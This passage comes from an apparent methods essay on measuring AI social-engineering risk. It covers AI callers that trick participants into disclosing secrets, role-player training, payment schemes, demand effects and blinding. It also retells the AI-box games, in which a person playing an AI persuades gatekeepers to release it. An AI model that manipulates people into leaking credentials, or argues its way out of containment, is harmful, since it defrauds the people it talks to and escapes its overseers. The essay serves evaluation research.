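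In a small extra experiment, Figueiredo and colleagues also replaced the AI with a professional ethical hacker, whom companies hire to test their defences. The hacker made the malicious call to 20 participants who had the strongest warning, and asked for the social security number. Ten disclosed it, compared with 8 of the 20 whom ViKing had called under the same conditions. The difference is well within chance, but samples this small could easily hide a real gap between the hacker and the AI. Changing the warning from the weakest to the strongest had lowered ViKing's success at obtaining the same secret from 14 of 20 to 8 of 20. The brief therefore appears to have mattered at least as much in this experiment as whether the attacker was a person or a machine.

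The researchers ran the four groups one after another instead of assigning each participant to a warning at random, so something other than the warnings could have changed between groups, such as the mix of people available on Prolific. The decline is too large and steady to be due to chance, and the warnings are by far the most likely cause, but random assignment would have ruled out other explanations like these.

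The participants were also an unusual group. The researchers recruited only people who had agreed in advance to take part in studies that use deception, and paid them £12 an hour whether or not they protected the secret. Such people may be quicker to suspect a trick, or they may have learned that nothing bad happens to them in studies. These two effects would bias the results in opposite directions.

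Of the 1,099 people who started the task, 781 returned it, meaning they left without submitting anything, and another 20 ran out of time. The researchers suspect that many had opened several studies at once to reserve a place, which wouldn't harm the results. But participants also had to supply a working phone number and their first name. If cautious people left at that point, those who stayed would have been easier to deceive than average. Of the 298 who finished, the researchers rejected 38, more than half of them because an answering machine took the call, and excluded another 20, nearly all because of technical problems. The confidence intervals in the table don't account for any of these dropouts, rejections or exclusions.

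Finally, ViKing used an old model, a November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, with separate programs to transcribe the participant's speech and voice the reply. In a quarter of calls, the average delay before a reply was more than 2.1 seconds. After learning that the callers had been AI, 82% of participants said they had suspected it at once or after a few exchanges. Current models are several generations ahead and can process speech directly, so the 52% figure does not show what they could achieve. The lesson about the brief is more likely to last, because it concerns how people respond to instructions.

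### Training players and checking their work

A one-minute video is enough to prepare someone who will take only three calls, but a trained role-player may handle dozens of conversations with several models and has to present the same help desk to each. The best guide to preparing such players comes from medicine, which has used standardised patients since the 1960s. These are people trained to portray an illness realistically and consistently for students, exams and research.

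The amount of training varies widely. In *The effect of de-escalation simulation training on empowerment and confidence*, the people who played aggressive psychiatric patients for nursing students attended a six-hour workshop, and Merdas and colleagues gave their pharmacy visitors eight hours of training. The players in *The social and behavioral influences (SBI) study*, who had to convince practising doctors that they were real cancer patients in pain, received 50 hours, including a three-day course. Players in a text-based test should need far less, because the AI can't see their faces.

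Abshire and colleagues describe the process in most detail. They held two rounds of auditions. In the second, they checked whether each candidate could change a performance in response to criticism, and brought in new doctors who behaved differently from the first ones. The three actors they hired read through the script with the researchers, rehearsed on video with a doctor who was not in the trial, and reviewed the recordings as a group. They repeated the rehearsal and review three times. Merdas and colleagues had players rehearse until they delivered all the required information in the permitted order and stopped revealing hidden information too early. For an AI test, at least some rehearsals should be with a model, because a human stand-in is unlikely to refer confidently to a conversation that never took place, as a model might.

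Once the trial began, two doctors independently reviewed the video and transcript of every performance and marked the actors' errors as minor or major. They counted "I guess I'm the decision-maker" as a minor error, because the daughter wasn't supposed to know how hospitals choose who decides for a patient. If an actor said that she didn't know what something meant, they marked a major error, because it invited the doctor to explain the prognosis, which was what the trial was measuring.

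Evaluators could use the same distinction between minor and major errors. Getting the fictional company's opening hours wrong would usually be minor. Telling the AI, unprompted, that the desk also accepts a manager's name would be major. Giving in to the AI would not be an error, as long as the player understood the procedure and chose to break it. Every conversation passes through software, so evaluators have a complete transcript to check.

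Regularly checking actors' performances seems to reduce errors. Abshire and colleagues brought the actors together for feedback after nine performances, and the rate of major errors then fell by 75% and stayed low for the rest of the 116 performances. Some of that improvement probably came from practice, as errors fell fastest during each actor's first dozen performances and there was no comparison group without feedback. The three actors had the same script and training but made significantly different numbers of errors.

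### Drift and disagreement

A long test also carries a risk of drift, a gradual change in how a player performs a part. The medical evidence is mixed. *Accuracy of portrayal by standardized patients* (Baig, Beran and colleagues, 2014) cites research by Tamblyn and others that put players' overall accuracy at 93.4%. Accuracy was worst at the start of the day, improved by the fourth to sixth session and then declined again after the seventh to tenth. Baig and colleagues compared early and late performances in their own recordings and found no such effect. *Reliability in Healthcare Simulation Setting*, a review, describes a study in which people played the parent or grandparent of a child with delayed speech, and fatigue from the emotional work made their performances less reliable. Hours of resisting a manipulative AI could well affect players in the same way.

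Supervised players tend to improve over longer periods. In *Simulated patients' role-portrayal in the clinical skills part*, Schnabel, Bauer and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,803 observed performances from five rounds of the Swiss medical licensing exam between 2016 and 2021. Ratings rose slightly over the period, and in the 2021 exam observers rarely disagreed with statements that the portrayal was correct. However, trainers did most of the observing, and they often rated players whom they or their colleagues had trained.

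These findings are about keeping to a script, but a player's behaviour in an AI test can drift without breaking any rule in the brief. A help-desk player who grows more suspicious with each attack may still get every fact and procedure right, so a checklist would not show the change. To detect it, the evaluator could send each player the same set of messages at the beginning, middle and end of the test and compare the responses, although players might recognise messages that were too distinctive.

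Feedback could even make this kind of drift worse. In the sessions that Abshire and colleagues held, actors shared techniques for recognising which of a doctor's remarks required a scripted response. That was useful in a trial of doctors, but if help-desk players compared notes on how to recognise an attack, the evaluator would be training the targets halfway through the test. Feedback in an AI test should therefore cover the facts and the procedure, but not whether the player was right to comply.

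Evaluators also need to know whether different players perform the part alike. Researchers often report Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Before the pharmacy visits began, Merdas and colleagues had two raters score 36 recorded rehearsals, and kappa for individual items ranged from 0.80 to 0.95. The raters agreed strongly about what they saw, but this does not establish that the players performed alike, because two raters can agree perfectly that two players are behaving differently.

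Baig and colleagues filmed an exam in Alberta for doctors who had trained abroad. Six women played the same emergency patient from the same guidelines, and assessors reviewed six of each woman's encounters. One woman volunteered information about the patient's main complaint in all six. The other five never did, although three of them had the same trainer as her. Every woman volunteered information about the patient's gynaecological history, in anywhere from one to all six of her encounters. How much a candidate had to draw out therefore depended partly on which player they met. If players varied like this in an AI test, a model paired with a talkative one would look better at extracting information than it was.

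The simplest protection is to have every player face every model, in varying order. In the pharmacy study, by contrast, each of the three scenarios had its own pair of players, women in one and men in the other two, so the researchers could not separate the effect of the scenario from the effect of the players. It also helps if players don't know which model they are talking to, just as the players in the psychiatric nursing study didn't know which group of students they were facing.

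Training should ensure that players agree on the company's rules but leave them free to differ on whether a caller deserves an exception. Real help-desk workers differ in how readily they make exceptions, and if training removed all such differences, ten players would be little more informative than one.

### Who gets to be a player

The selection of players can distort a test before any training begins. Online studies often include attention checks, which screen out people who answer without reading. That is reasonable in most research, but inattentive people may be the ones who fall for fraud.

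Matsuura, Hasegawa and colleagues (2021), in *Careless Participants Are Essential for Our Phishing Study*, studied carelessness among 600 online workers, half from Prolific and half from Amazon Mechanical Turk. The participants played the recipient of 14 emails, half of them phishing, and judged which were which. They also faced several checks for carelessness. In the hardest, a long question about courses in information literacy ended with an instruction to ignore the question and select the third option. About 41% of the Prolific participants missed that instruction but gave honest answers elsewhere, so an evaluator who relied on this check would exclude them.

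It is less clear than the title suggests whether those people are easier to deceive. On Mechanical Turk, honest participants who missed the instruction differed significantly from those who followed it in recognising both phishing and legitimate email. On Prolific, they differed only on legitimate email. The researchers had also told everyone that some emails were phishing, and the many checks may have made people more attentive than usual. The study gives evaluators good reason to be careful with attention checks, but it does not show that the checks remove the most gullible people.

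Some screening is still necessary. About four in ten of the Mechanical Turk workers rushed through the survey or gave worthless written answers, a few of them copied from the internet. Many of these workers called every email phishing, which made them look excellent at detecting fraud. An evaluator should exclude people who aren't really taking part, but keep those who take part carelessly. In the Lisbon experiment, exclusions made little difference because the researchers rejected only seven people for low effort. If all seven had disclosed the secret, the overall disclosure rate would have risen from 52% to 53%.

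The selection of trained role-players is much stricter than any attention check. People who pass two auditions and respond well to criticism are probably more attentive than the average employee, and may also be more eager to follow instructions. Companies don't choose their night-shift help-desk staff this way. Evaluators can reduce the mismatch by recruiting people who have done the job. Abshire and colleagues hired only actors who had spoken up for a relative in hospital, and had them edit the script to sound like local speech. Former help-desk workers could edit a password-reset script in the same way, and would know from experience how often genuine callers forget their staff number.

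Evaluators can also replace general attention checks with questions about the brief. Before the first call, they can ask each player which requests the desk may grant and what proof it requires, and explain the brief again to anyone who answers wrongly. This gives all players the same understanding of the job without removing careless players from the test.

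## What players stand to gain or lose

A player can answer every question about the brief correctly and still not care whether the secret gets out. Flat pay, as in the Lisbon experiment, gives the player none of the reasons for caution that an employee or a fraud victim has.

A player may just want to finish. If refusing means ten more minutes of argument with a caller who won't give up, the player may reset the password to end the call. If the brief lets players hang up, refusing is just as quick. The evaluator could then be measuring which choice ended the call sooner. Money can give players better motives, but the score will depend on how much the evaluator pays them for serving callers and how much for keeping secrets.

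### Giving players a motive

Economists have the same problem in laboratory markets, where participants trade tokens that are worth nothing. Their solution, called induced value, is to pay participants in a way that gives them the motives the theory requires. For example, if the experimenter promises a buyer $3 for each token, the buyer keeps 50 cents on a token bought for $2.50, and so has a reason to bargain. Vernon Smith set out the theory of induced value in *Experimental economics* (1976) and discussed its limits in *Relevance of Laboratory Experiments to Testing Resource Allocation Theory* (1980).

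Paying players relies on the modest assumption that if two options differ only in how much money they bring, and choosing costs nothing, people will take the one that brings more. Smith argues that relying on payments doesn't make laboratory markets artificial, because shares and banknotes also get their value from what the holder can claim with them. By the same reasoning, a fictional password becomes worth protecting once losing it costs the player £3.

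Payment gives players a reason to protect the password only if it depends on what they do during the call. A fee for turning up gives them none, however generous it is. The payment also has to outweigh the player's other motives. Thinking and acting take effort, so Smith's experiments paid traders a 5-cent commission on top of their profits. People also care about what others receive, and they may enjoy winning for its own sake, which Smith calls "game value".

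Game value does little harm when it favours the same choice as the money, but in a test of social engineering the two may favour different choices. A player who treats the call as a contest will enjoy catching an attacker but not resetting a genuine caller's password. This probably makes players stricter than employees, for whom most calls are just work.

An experimenter can also pay participants nothing and tell them to act as if their profits were real. Smith thought this could be informative, but warned that the results are more likely to vary with the experimenter, the participants and the difficulty of the task. Two evaluators who gave the same brief to unpaid players could therefore get different compliance rates for the same AI.

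Many researchers who study how people make decisions with the help of AI use incentives. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026) reviewed 97 papers in that field and found 36 that mention using or varying incentives for a particular purpose, usually to make the experiment more realistic.

### How people choose when the stakes are imaginary

Hypothetical bias is the difference between what people say they would do and what they do when the consequences are real. Economists have measured it mostly by comparing what people say they would pay for something with what they actually pay. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, by Murphy, Allen and colleagues, covers 83 such comparisons from 28 studies. The median ratio of hypothetical to actual payment was 1.35. The mean was 2.60 because a few ratios were much higher, the largest about 25 to 1.

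Other reviews give different figures. Schmidt and Bijmolt, in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, found an average bias of 21%. *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods* reports a pooled ratio of 1.79. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, which draws on 87 studies, concludes that people overstate what they would pay by a factor of two.

An evaluator can't correct a compliance rate by dividing it by one of these numbers, because they come from people valuing goods, not dealing with fraudsters. They do suggest that people are freer with imaginary money than with their own, so players may pay a scammer too readily. The bias probably also depends on the size of the sum. The model Murphy and colleagues fitted to their data predicts almost no bias when someone says they would pay $10, but a bias of a factor of two at $32.50. A brief in which the victim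 stands to lose £20,000 is far outside that range.

Imaginary stakes can also fail to make people cautious. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) describes an experiment in which the economists Holt and Laury had people choose between gambles. People took fewer risks as the stakes rose when the payoffs were real, but took similar risks at low and high stakes when the payoffs were hypothetical. Writing "you will be dismissed if you reset the wrong account" in a help-desk player's brief may therefore not make the player more careful.

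In an experiment reported in *Real incentives really matter* (Drobner, Goerg and Kopsacheilis, 2026), imaginary incentives produced a little extra effort, but far less than real ones did. Some economists now doubt that real money matters so much, and the paper cites a series of recent studies that found little or no difference between real and imaginary incentives, including a 2022 meta-analysis of how people weigh money now against money later. The experiment measured effort instead of preferences. Its result is probably the better guide for a help-desk test, because checking a caller's identity takes effort, while stating a preference takes almost none.

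Real money can also change how much people differ. In a dictator game, one person decides how to split a sum with another, who has no say. *Paying £1(£5) or nothing in dictator games* (2026) reports an online version with 1,195 people. Those who divided imaginary money clustered around an equal split, while those who divided a real £1 made more varied choices. The same thing happened with 308 people and £5. Role-players with no real money at stake may likewise cluster around the textbook answer, leaving the test with too few of the unusually careless or suspicious people whom an attacker would meet in a real company.

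Putting real money at stake could change the gap between two models' compliance rates even if the average rate stayed the same. A model that succeeds by wearing people down might do well against players who only want to finish, but much worse against players who could lose a bonus.

### How the payments set the score

Suppose a help-desk player earns £1 for each legitimate request served, loses £3 for each leak to an attacker, and gets nothing for refusing. Let q be the player's belief that the caller is malicious, as a probability. Serving the caller earns £1 with probability 1 − q and loses £3 with probability q, so it pays on average only if

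(1 − q) × 1 > q × 3, which means q < 0.25.

A player who cares only about the money should therefore help anyone who seems less than 25% likely to be an attacker. More generally, if serving a genuine caller earns g and a leak costs L, the threshold is g / (g + L).

Suppose ten players receive the same call, and their individual estimates of the chance that it is an attack are 4%, 8%, 15%, 20%, 30%, 38%, 45%, 60%, 75% and 90%. The table shows how many would comply under each of five payment schemes.

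| Payments | Serve the caller if q is below | Players who comply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Earn £1 for serving a genuine caller, lose £1 for a leak | 0.50 | 7 of 10 |
| Earn £1, lose £3 | 0.25 | 4 of 10 |
| Earn £1, lose £9 | 0.10 | 2 of 10 |
| Earn £1, lose £3, and also lose £1 for refusing a genuine caller | 0.40 | 6 of 10 |
| Earn nothing for serving, lose £3 for a leak | Never serve | 0 of 10 |

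The AI, the conversation and the players' suspicions are the same in every row, but the compliance rate ranges from 0% to 70%. An evaluator could therefore make the AI look dangerous or harmless by changing only the payments.

The last row rewards only secrecy, since a player who starts with £3 and loses it after a leak faces the same payoffs as one who earns £3 for keeping the secret. Players then do best by refusing everyone, which they can do without listening to the AI. Such a bonus still appeals to evaluators because they want to know whether players keep secrets. The fourth row is closer to a real help desk, where a worker who turns away a genuine employee can expect a complaint.

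Real players won't follow this arithmetic exactly, and most will want to check the caller's identity before deciding. Suppose a check always exposes an attacker but takes time in which the player could have earned 15p. Under the £1 and £3 scheme, checking pays better than serving immediately when q is above 0.05, and better than refusing when q is below 0.85. A sensible player will therefore check nearly every doubtful caller, and the AI will have to get past the check. If the test has no way to check, players can only guess, and the AI only needs to keep their suspicion below the threshold at which refusing pays better than serving.

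The player's best choice also depends on how many callers are attackers, not just on the payments. Suppose one caller in a hundred is an attacker, and the player knows this from the brief. The odds of an attack start at 1 to 99 and must reach 1 to 3 before the player should refuse, so the caller would have to do something an attacker is 33 times as likely to do as an honest employee. If half the callers are attackers and the player knows it, the odds start at 1 to 1, and the player should refuse anyone who doesn't offer some reassurance.

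To set the rewards and penalties, an evaluator could ask help-desk managers how many genuine callers they would turn away to prevent one wrongful reset. If they say three, a wrongful reset should cost the player three times what they earn for helping a genuine caller. Managers may well disagree, in which case the evaluator can run the test under two or more schemes and report how much the compliance rate changes.

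### The AI-box games

The best-known game with a bonus for holding out used a person in place of the AI. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, was arguing with people who thought a superhuman AI would be safe if it could communicate only by text. He offered to play the AI in a private chat of at least two hours, while a sceptic played the gatekeeper who could release it. He promised the gatekeeper $10 for keeping the AI in, and raised this to $20 for a second game with someone else. Both gatekeepers let the AI out.

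The table's last row lists the payments. A gatekeeper could collect the money by typing "no" for two hours, and the rules Yudkowsky later wrote down allow gatekeepers to drop out of character. That makes the two results surprising, but $10 is a small reward for two hours, and a gatekeeper's curiosity or interest in the argument could easily outweigh it.

Yudkowsky later played three more games in which the gatekeepers staked thousands of dollars of their own on holding out. He won the first and lost the other two. The gatekeeper who lost had intended to be indifferent to the money, and afterwards doubted that Yudkowsky could beat anyone with a real motive to win. Larger stakes may therefore have made gatekeepers more resistant, but five games with different gatekeepers can't establish that. Yudkowsky called the original two results "strictly anecdotal evidence", and both sides kept the conversations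 secret, so nobody else can examine what persuaded the gatekeepers.

The bet gave gatekeepers a penalty for failing, as a real guard would have, though the penalty was small in the first two games. They gained nothing real by letting the AI out, whereas the owner of a useful AI might gain a lot. The bet also rewarded gatekeepers for ignoring good arguments, because even those who became convinced that release was best for the imaginary world had to give up real money to act on that belief.

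The rules also exclude much of what social engineers do. The gatekeeper has to release the AI knowingly and voluntarily, so tricking someone into typing the words doesn't count. The person playing the AI may promise anything within the story but may not offer the gatekeeper real money. Evaluators who pay their players need a similar rule. An AI that learned about a £3 penalty might offer to reimburse it, and the player would need to know whether the offer could be real.

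### Paying for speed and accuracy

Kelley and Bertenthal, in *Real-World Decision Making*, used payments that favoured the risky choice. They paid online workers $2 to decide whether it was safe to log in to each of 16 imitation websites, plus a bonus that shrank as time passed. Participants had to wait 20 seconds if they refused to log in to a safe site, but only 10 if they logged in to an unsafe one.

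On these penalties alone, logging in was the better choice unless the participant thought the site was more than two-thirds likely to be unsafe. Half the sites were unsafe, so someone who couldn't tell safe sites from unsafe ones should have logged in to all of them. Participants logged in to 61% of the unencrypted sites and 65% of the sites with a false address, compared with about 85% of the safe ones, so they had evidently noticed some of the warning signs. But the first two figures aren't a good measure of how careless people are online, because the payments made some of those risky logins sensible.

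Kelley explains that the penalties were unequal because participants clicked the "back" button faster than the login button, which moved around. The researchers wanted to put people under time pressure. The payments reproduced a shopper's hurry but not the harm of a stolen account, which is much worse than having to leave a safe website. Kelley and Bertenthal accept that the lack of personal risk may have made participants less careful, though they believe the penalties encouraged care. They had no comparison group without time pressure, so the size of the pressure's effect is unknown.

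### Points towards a prize

In *Evaluating Social Engineering Risks in AI-based Interaction using Biometrics and a Gaming Setup*, Daza, Irigoyen and colleagues (2026) rewarded participants less directly, with points that increased their chance of a final reward. Their platform, AIriskEval-gaming, records people's faces, eye movements and heart rates while they play games with an AI. In its first dataset, 15 participants played with GPT-5.4, which the researchers had set up to be calculating and self-interested. The participants knew what the researchers would record and why.

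In the first game, the participant and the AI had to share a limited supply of oxygen. If both shared, each got 2 points, and if both stole, neither got any. If only one stole, the thief got 3 points and the other got 1. About 91% of participants shared, which looks like misplaced trust in a selfish partner. (The published percentages fit 11 games, not 15, so this was probably 10 people.)

The payoffs suggest another explanation. The researchers describe the game as an adapted Prisoner's Dilemma, in which stealing would normally score higher whatever the other side did. In this version, a participant who expected the AI to steal would get 1 point by sharing and nothing by stealing. Counting only the points from this game, anyone who thought the AI more likely than not to steal should have shared, so sharing could be a sign of suspicion. Winning the first game also gave control of the second,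 which gave participants some reason to steal, but an evaluator still can't tell from the choice whether a participant trusted the AI.

In the second game, one side proposed how to divide some points, and the other could accept the offer or reject it and leave both with nothing. Participants rejected every 90–10 split that the AI proposed in its own favour. Their concern for what others receive, which Smith described, outweighed the points they would have earned by accepting.

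The points reproduced the temptation to cooperate with a partner who may take advantage, but not the risk of disclosing something, since the participants had no secret to protect. A slightly better chance of a prize is also a weaker incentive than cash for each decision.

### Real donations

Another approach is to let the AI ask for money that participants could otherwise keep. Google DeepMind ran persuasion tests with participants' bonus money in 2024. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) gave 2,888 people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, each person had a text conversation with Claude Opus 4.6, with a professional fundraiser, or, in the control group, with an AI about something unrelated. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was human.

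Claude raised the average donation by 21 pence over the control group, with a 95% confidence interval of about 17 to 26. The fundraisers raised it by 7 pence, with an interval of about 2 to 12. All the participants acted as themselves, and anything they gave reduced the amount they took home, so the result is much stronger evidence about behaviour than a player's decision to spend a fictional character's savings.

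The payment reproduced the ordinary reluctance to part with money but not the fear of being cheated, because the charity was real and the researchers had told Claude to explain what donations achieve. The nearest crime would be a fake charity appeal, but its victims give money they already had, often much more than £1. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the stakes as low.

The fundraisers who acted as human persuaders also had good reasons to try hard. They earned £140 an hour and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Evaluators who compare an AI with human fraudsters should offer similar incentives to the people playing the fraudsters, because an AI will look more impressive when compared with a human attacker who doesn't care about winning.

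Evaluators could adapt the donation design to a role-played fraud. The player's bonus, perhaps £5, would stand for the victim's savings, and the player would keep whatever the AI failed to obtain. To avoid rewarding players who refuse every caller, evaluators would include some calls from the victim's real bank, and ignoring its warnings would also cost the player money. Losing £5 of a researcher's money would still be easier than losing £5,000 of one's own. Experiments in which people risk their own bank accounts come closer to a real loss, but they expose people to some of the danger that role-play is supposed to remove.

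## Pressure to behave as the experimenter expects

Players who have little money at stake may still care what the evaluator thinks of them. Orne (1962), in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, argued that people in a study try to work out its purpose and behave in a way that supports it. He used the term "demand characteristics" for all the cues that suggest what the researcher hopes to find, including the recruitment notice, rumours about the study, the researcher's manner and the procedure itself. For example, someone who takes the same test twice, with a treatment in between, will guess that the treatment should change their score.

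A role-played test of an AI contains many cues about what the experimenter expects. The job advertisement may mention AI safety, and the training may include an hour on identity checks.

### How far participants will go

Orne's colleagues asked some acquaintances for a favour, then asked them to do five push-ups. The acquaintances usually asked "Why?" Other people, who had agreed to take part in an experiment, asked "Where?" when given the same request.

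The team then looked for a task so pointless that people would refuse it. They gave participants about 2,000 sheets of random digits, each requiring 224 additions, and left the room. The experimenter gave up first, after five and a half hours. In another version, a card told participants to tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces and start the next. Most still carried on for hours, and explained afterwards that they had taken it for a test of endurance or something similar. These were informal trials with three or four people in each group, but they suggest that a player might grant an AI's strange request because they assume the study requires it. The researcher Andrew Patrick later raised this possibility as an objection to an experiment on online banking.

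A more careful experiment concerned sensory deprivation, in which people spend hours with little to see or hear. Orne suspected that the alarming safety precautions caused some of the reported effects. Two groups each spent four hours in a well-lit room with ice water and a sandwich. One group had a red panic button, while researchers gave the other no button and told them they were only a control group. Of 14 measures taken before and after, 13 differed between the groups in the direction Orne had predicted, though only six passed a lenient test of significance.

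Offering players in an AI test a way to stop, and warning them that the caller may try to manipulate them, gives them reason to expect something sinister. Evaluators can't drop these precautions, but they can at least apply them equally to every group of players.

### What players may be trying to do

Orne thought that participants mainly want the study to succeed. They often asked him afterwards, "Did I ruin the experiment?" A player who believes that the evaluator wants a dangerous result may therefore let the AI win, perhaps without meaning to. Orne believed that people respond to cues about what the experimenter wants largely without noticing, so a player might find the locked-out sales manager a little more convincing than they otherwise would.

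People also want to look competent. Orne ranked this below the wish to be useful, but it may well come first in a test of social engineering, because being tricked is embarrassing. Players who think the evaluator is judging their vigilance will resist. This could explain part of the fall in disclosure in the Lisbon experiment, since players who are warned about telephone attackers learn a fact about the company but can also guess what the researchers would like to see.

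Some people do the opposite of what they think the researcher wants. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, cite earlier research on these "negativistic" subjects and on others who don't care what the researcher wants. Even cooperative people may overcorrect. Orne suspected that cues are strongest when they are clear but not blatant, because participants who fully realize what the researcher expects try too hard to be honest.

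The direction of the pressure also depends on who runs the test. Players may assume that a developer wants its own model to look harmless and that a safety institute wants it to look dangerous. The two organizations could then measure different compliance rates with the same model and the same brief.

### Why trained players are more exposed

A trained role-player depends on the evaluator for work, since the evaluator reads the transcripts and decides whom to hire for the next test. Mummolo and Peterson describe a weaker form of this dependence among Mechanical Turk workers, who watch for signs of what researchers want because they need good ratings to keep getting work. Those workers never meet the researcher, whereas a trained player may spend days with the evaluator's staff and can pick up what they hope to see from small reactions in rehearsal.

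Repetition makes an experiment's purpose easier to guess. In Mummolo and Peterson's surveys, a third of the respondents given no hint could pick out the hypothesis from a list of six or seven, about twice the rate of random guessing. Those respondents had usually seen only one version of the experiment, whereas someone playing a help-desk worker has seen many by the thirtieth call and probably knows what the evaluator is comparing.

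However, studies that Mummolo and Peterson cite found smaller experimental effects among experienced online participants than among new ones, which suggests that some people stop trying to help the experimenter as they gain experience.

An evaluator can ask players what they believed, but Orne warned of a "pact of ignorance". Participants know that guessing the study's purpose may disqualify their data, and researchers don't want to lose the data, so neither side pushes for a frank answer. A player who hopes for more work has an extra reason to seem naive. Orne advised starting with an open question about what the study was for, refusing to accept "I don't know", and asking specific questions later. The interviewer should not know how the participant behaved.

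### Asking some players to fake the effect

In his research on hypnosis, Orne used the real-simulator design to test whether people did things because they were hypnotised or because they thought hypnotised people should do them. He had people who could not be hypnotised pretend that they were. Another experimenter, who did not know who was pretending, put them and a hypnotised group through the same session. The pretenders fooled even well-trained hypnotists. Wherever they behaved like the hypnotised group, expectation alone could have produced the behaviour.

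To adapt it, an evaluator would randomly choose some players as simulators and give them the same brief and training as everyone else. A colleague with no other part in the test would then tell the simulators privately that their caller will ask for the password reset without trying to persuade them, and ask them to respond as they think players facing the real AI would. The staff who run the calls and score the transcripts would not know who the simulators are.

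If the evaluator privately told simulators to act persuaded, all of them would reset the password and the comparison would be worthless. They have to infer from the advertisement, the training and the brief whether players usually give in, just as a person who fakes hypnosis has to guess what hypnotised people do.

Suppose 45% of ordinary players reset the password. If only 5% of simulators do so, expectation is unlikely to explain the result. If 40% do, the AI's persuasive skill may have added very little. The 40% result would be less conclusive, because simulators are trying to solve a puzzle, and Orne cautioned that ordinary participants may not use the cues as fully. The simulators' results roughly indicate how much expectation could explain, but its actual effect on ordinary players may be smaller.

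Role-play blurs the comparison as well. Ordinary players are already imagining how somebody else would behave, so they are partly simulators themselves.

Orne also described a simpler check that needs no calls. The evaluator shows the materials to people from the same pool, who take no further part, and asks what they would do and what they think the researchers want to prove. If most of them predict the result that the test later produces, the materials may reveal the expected result to the role-players.

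### Bracketing the answer

A newer method measures this pressure by deliberately adding to it in both directions. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) told one group of participants that they expected more of a behaviour and another group that they expected less. If these open statements are stronger than any hidden pressure in the ordinary study, people's behaviour without pressure lies between the two groups' results.

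The researchers tried this online with about 19,000 people and 11 standard tasks from economics. Their weak wording began "We expect that participants who are shown these instructions will", followed by, for example, "invest more" or "invest less" than they normally would. The strong wording began "You will do us a favor if you". Behaviour in the "more" and "less" groups differed by an average of 0.13 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's choices vary) with the weak wording and about 0.6 with the strong. In a dictator game with $1 to divide, people gave an average of 43 cents when asked as a favour to give more, 25 cents when asked to give less, and 28 cents when there was no request.

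These shifts give a rough guide to how much a compliance rate might change. For a yes-or-no outcome with a rate of 40%, the standard deviation is √(0.4 × 0.6) ≈ 0.49, or 49 percentage points. The average weak shift would then be about 6 points and the average strong shift about 29. The table shows invented results with shifts of about these sizes for five groups of 200 players, all with the same brief and facing the same AI.

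| Sentence added to the evaluator's instructions | Players who reset the password |
| --- | --- |
| Strong: you will do us a favour if you grant fewer requests than you normally would | 54 of 200 (27%) |
| Weak: we expect players to grant fewer requests than they normally would | 74 of 200 (37%) |
| None | 80 of 200 (40%) |
| Weak: we expect players to grant more requests than they normally would | 88 of 200 (44%) |
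| Strong: you will do us a favour if you grant more requests than you normally would | 112 of 200 (56%) |

The weak bracket runs from 37% to 44%, and the strong one from 27% to 56%. Neither accounts for chance variation. Extending the weak bracket to the outer ends of the 95% intervals for its two groups widens it to 31% to 51%. An evaluator who had set a threshold of concern at 20% beforehand could report that the model exceeds it under every wording. With a threshold of 50%, the evaluator could not tell from the strong bracket whether the model exceeds it.

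The method can also bound the difference between two models. Suppose a second model's rate ranges from 24% to 30% under the weak wordings. The first model's lead is then between 7 points (37 − 30) and 20 points (44 − 24), before allowing for chance.

A bracket is valid only if most people go along with the request instead of defying it. De Quidt and colleagues checked this by having people do a task twice, the second time with the strong wording. About 65% moved in the requested direction, 30% did not move, and 5% moved the other way. The results were close to those from separate groups, so an evaluator with only ten trained players could have them all take their ordinary calls first and then a final batch with the extra sentence. However, even hundreds of calls to ten people would reveal little about how much people differ.

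The open statement must also outweigh whatever players already believe the evaluator wants. It plausibly would for someone recruited online an hour earlier, but one mild sentence may not be enough after a week of training, so the strong wording is safer for trained players. The statement must come only from the evaluator. If it also comes from the fictional company, players may mistake "grant more requests" for the help desk's policy, which would change the role they are playing.

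Paying players doesn't reliably protect against this pressure. Across three tasks, people responded about as strongly to the researchers' wishes when their choices had real payoffs as when they were hypothetical, though the stakes were only about $1. In a separate key-pressing speed task, stating those wishes strongly had around 3.5 times as much effect on people who earned nothing for their score as on those who earned a small bonus.

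De Quidt and colleagues also point out that an experimenter sometimes stands in for a real authority, such as an employer, and then the wish to please is part of what the researcher wants to study. Real help-desk workers think about what their manager would like. A player's wish to please the evaluator could represent this, but only if the evaluator seems to want what a manager would.

### Hiding who is on the line

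Evaluators can also keep players from knowing which model is calling, or whether the caller is human. This technique, called blinding, doesn't remove the pressure, but it stops the pressure from favouring one attacker. When an evaluator compares models A and B,

observed difference = true difference + (effect of pressure in A's calls − effect of pressure in B's calls).

If players can't tell model A from model B, the pressure should affect both results about equally and cancel out in the comparison. But if they know that B is the new model people are worried about, they may be more guarded with it, or more willing to let it succeed. Random assignment doesn't solve this, because players would still know which model they had.

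In a text-based test, the relay software can choose the attacker for each call, show every caller in the same layout, and delay replies so that their speed doesn't reveal an AI. The evaluator can also add human attackers to the mix of models and honest callers. Players can agree in advance to talk to either people or AI without being told which they are talking to.

Blinding can fail without the experimenter noticing. In Orne's example, patients in a drug trial realise they are taking a placebo because they lack the side effects that others on the ward have. Players may similarly recognise a model by a phrase it often uses. The evaluator can ask players at the end to guess who each caller was, and check whether they did better than chance. An AI is harder to disguise on voice calls. In the Lisbon experiment, most participants said they had soon suspected one.

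Scorers should also not know which model they are scoring. The software records whether a player reset a password, but partial success is more subjective, and a scorer who expects the newest model to be the most dangerous may read a vague answer as a disclosure. Software can remove the models' names from the transcripts and shuffle the transcripts before scoring. The staff who supervise players should not know which model is calling either, because they could pass on their expectations without meaning to.

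Readers can judge these precautions only if the evaluator publishes them. Klein and colleagues examined articles in two leading psychology journals and found that the method sections usually contained little or nothing about what might have shaped experimenters' expectations or participants' guesses. A report on a role-played test should include the advertisement, the training materials and a record of who knew what.

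### How serious is the problem?

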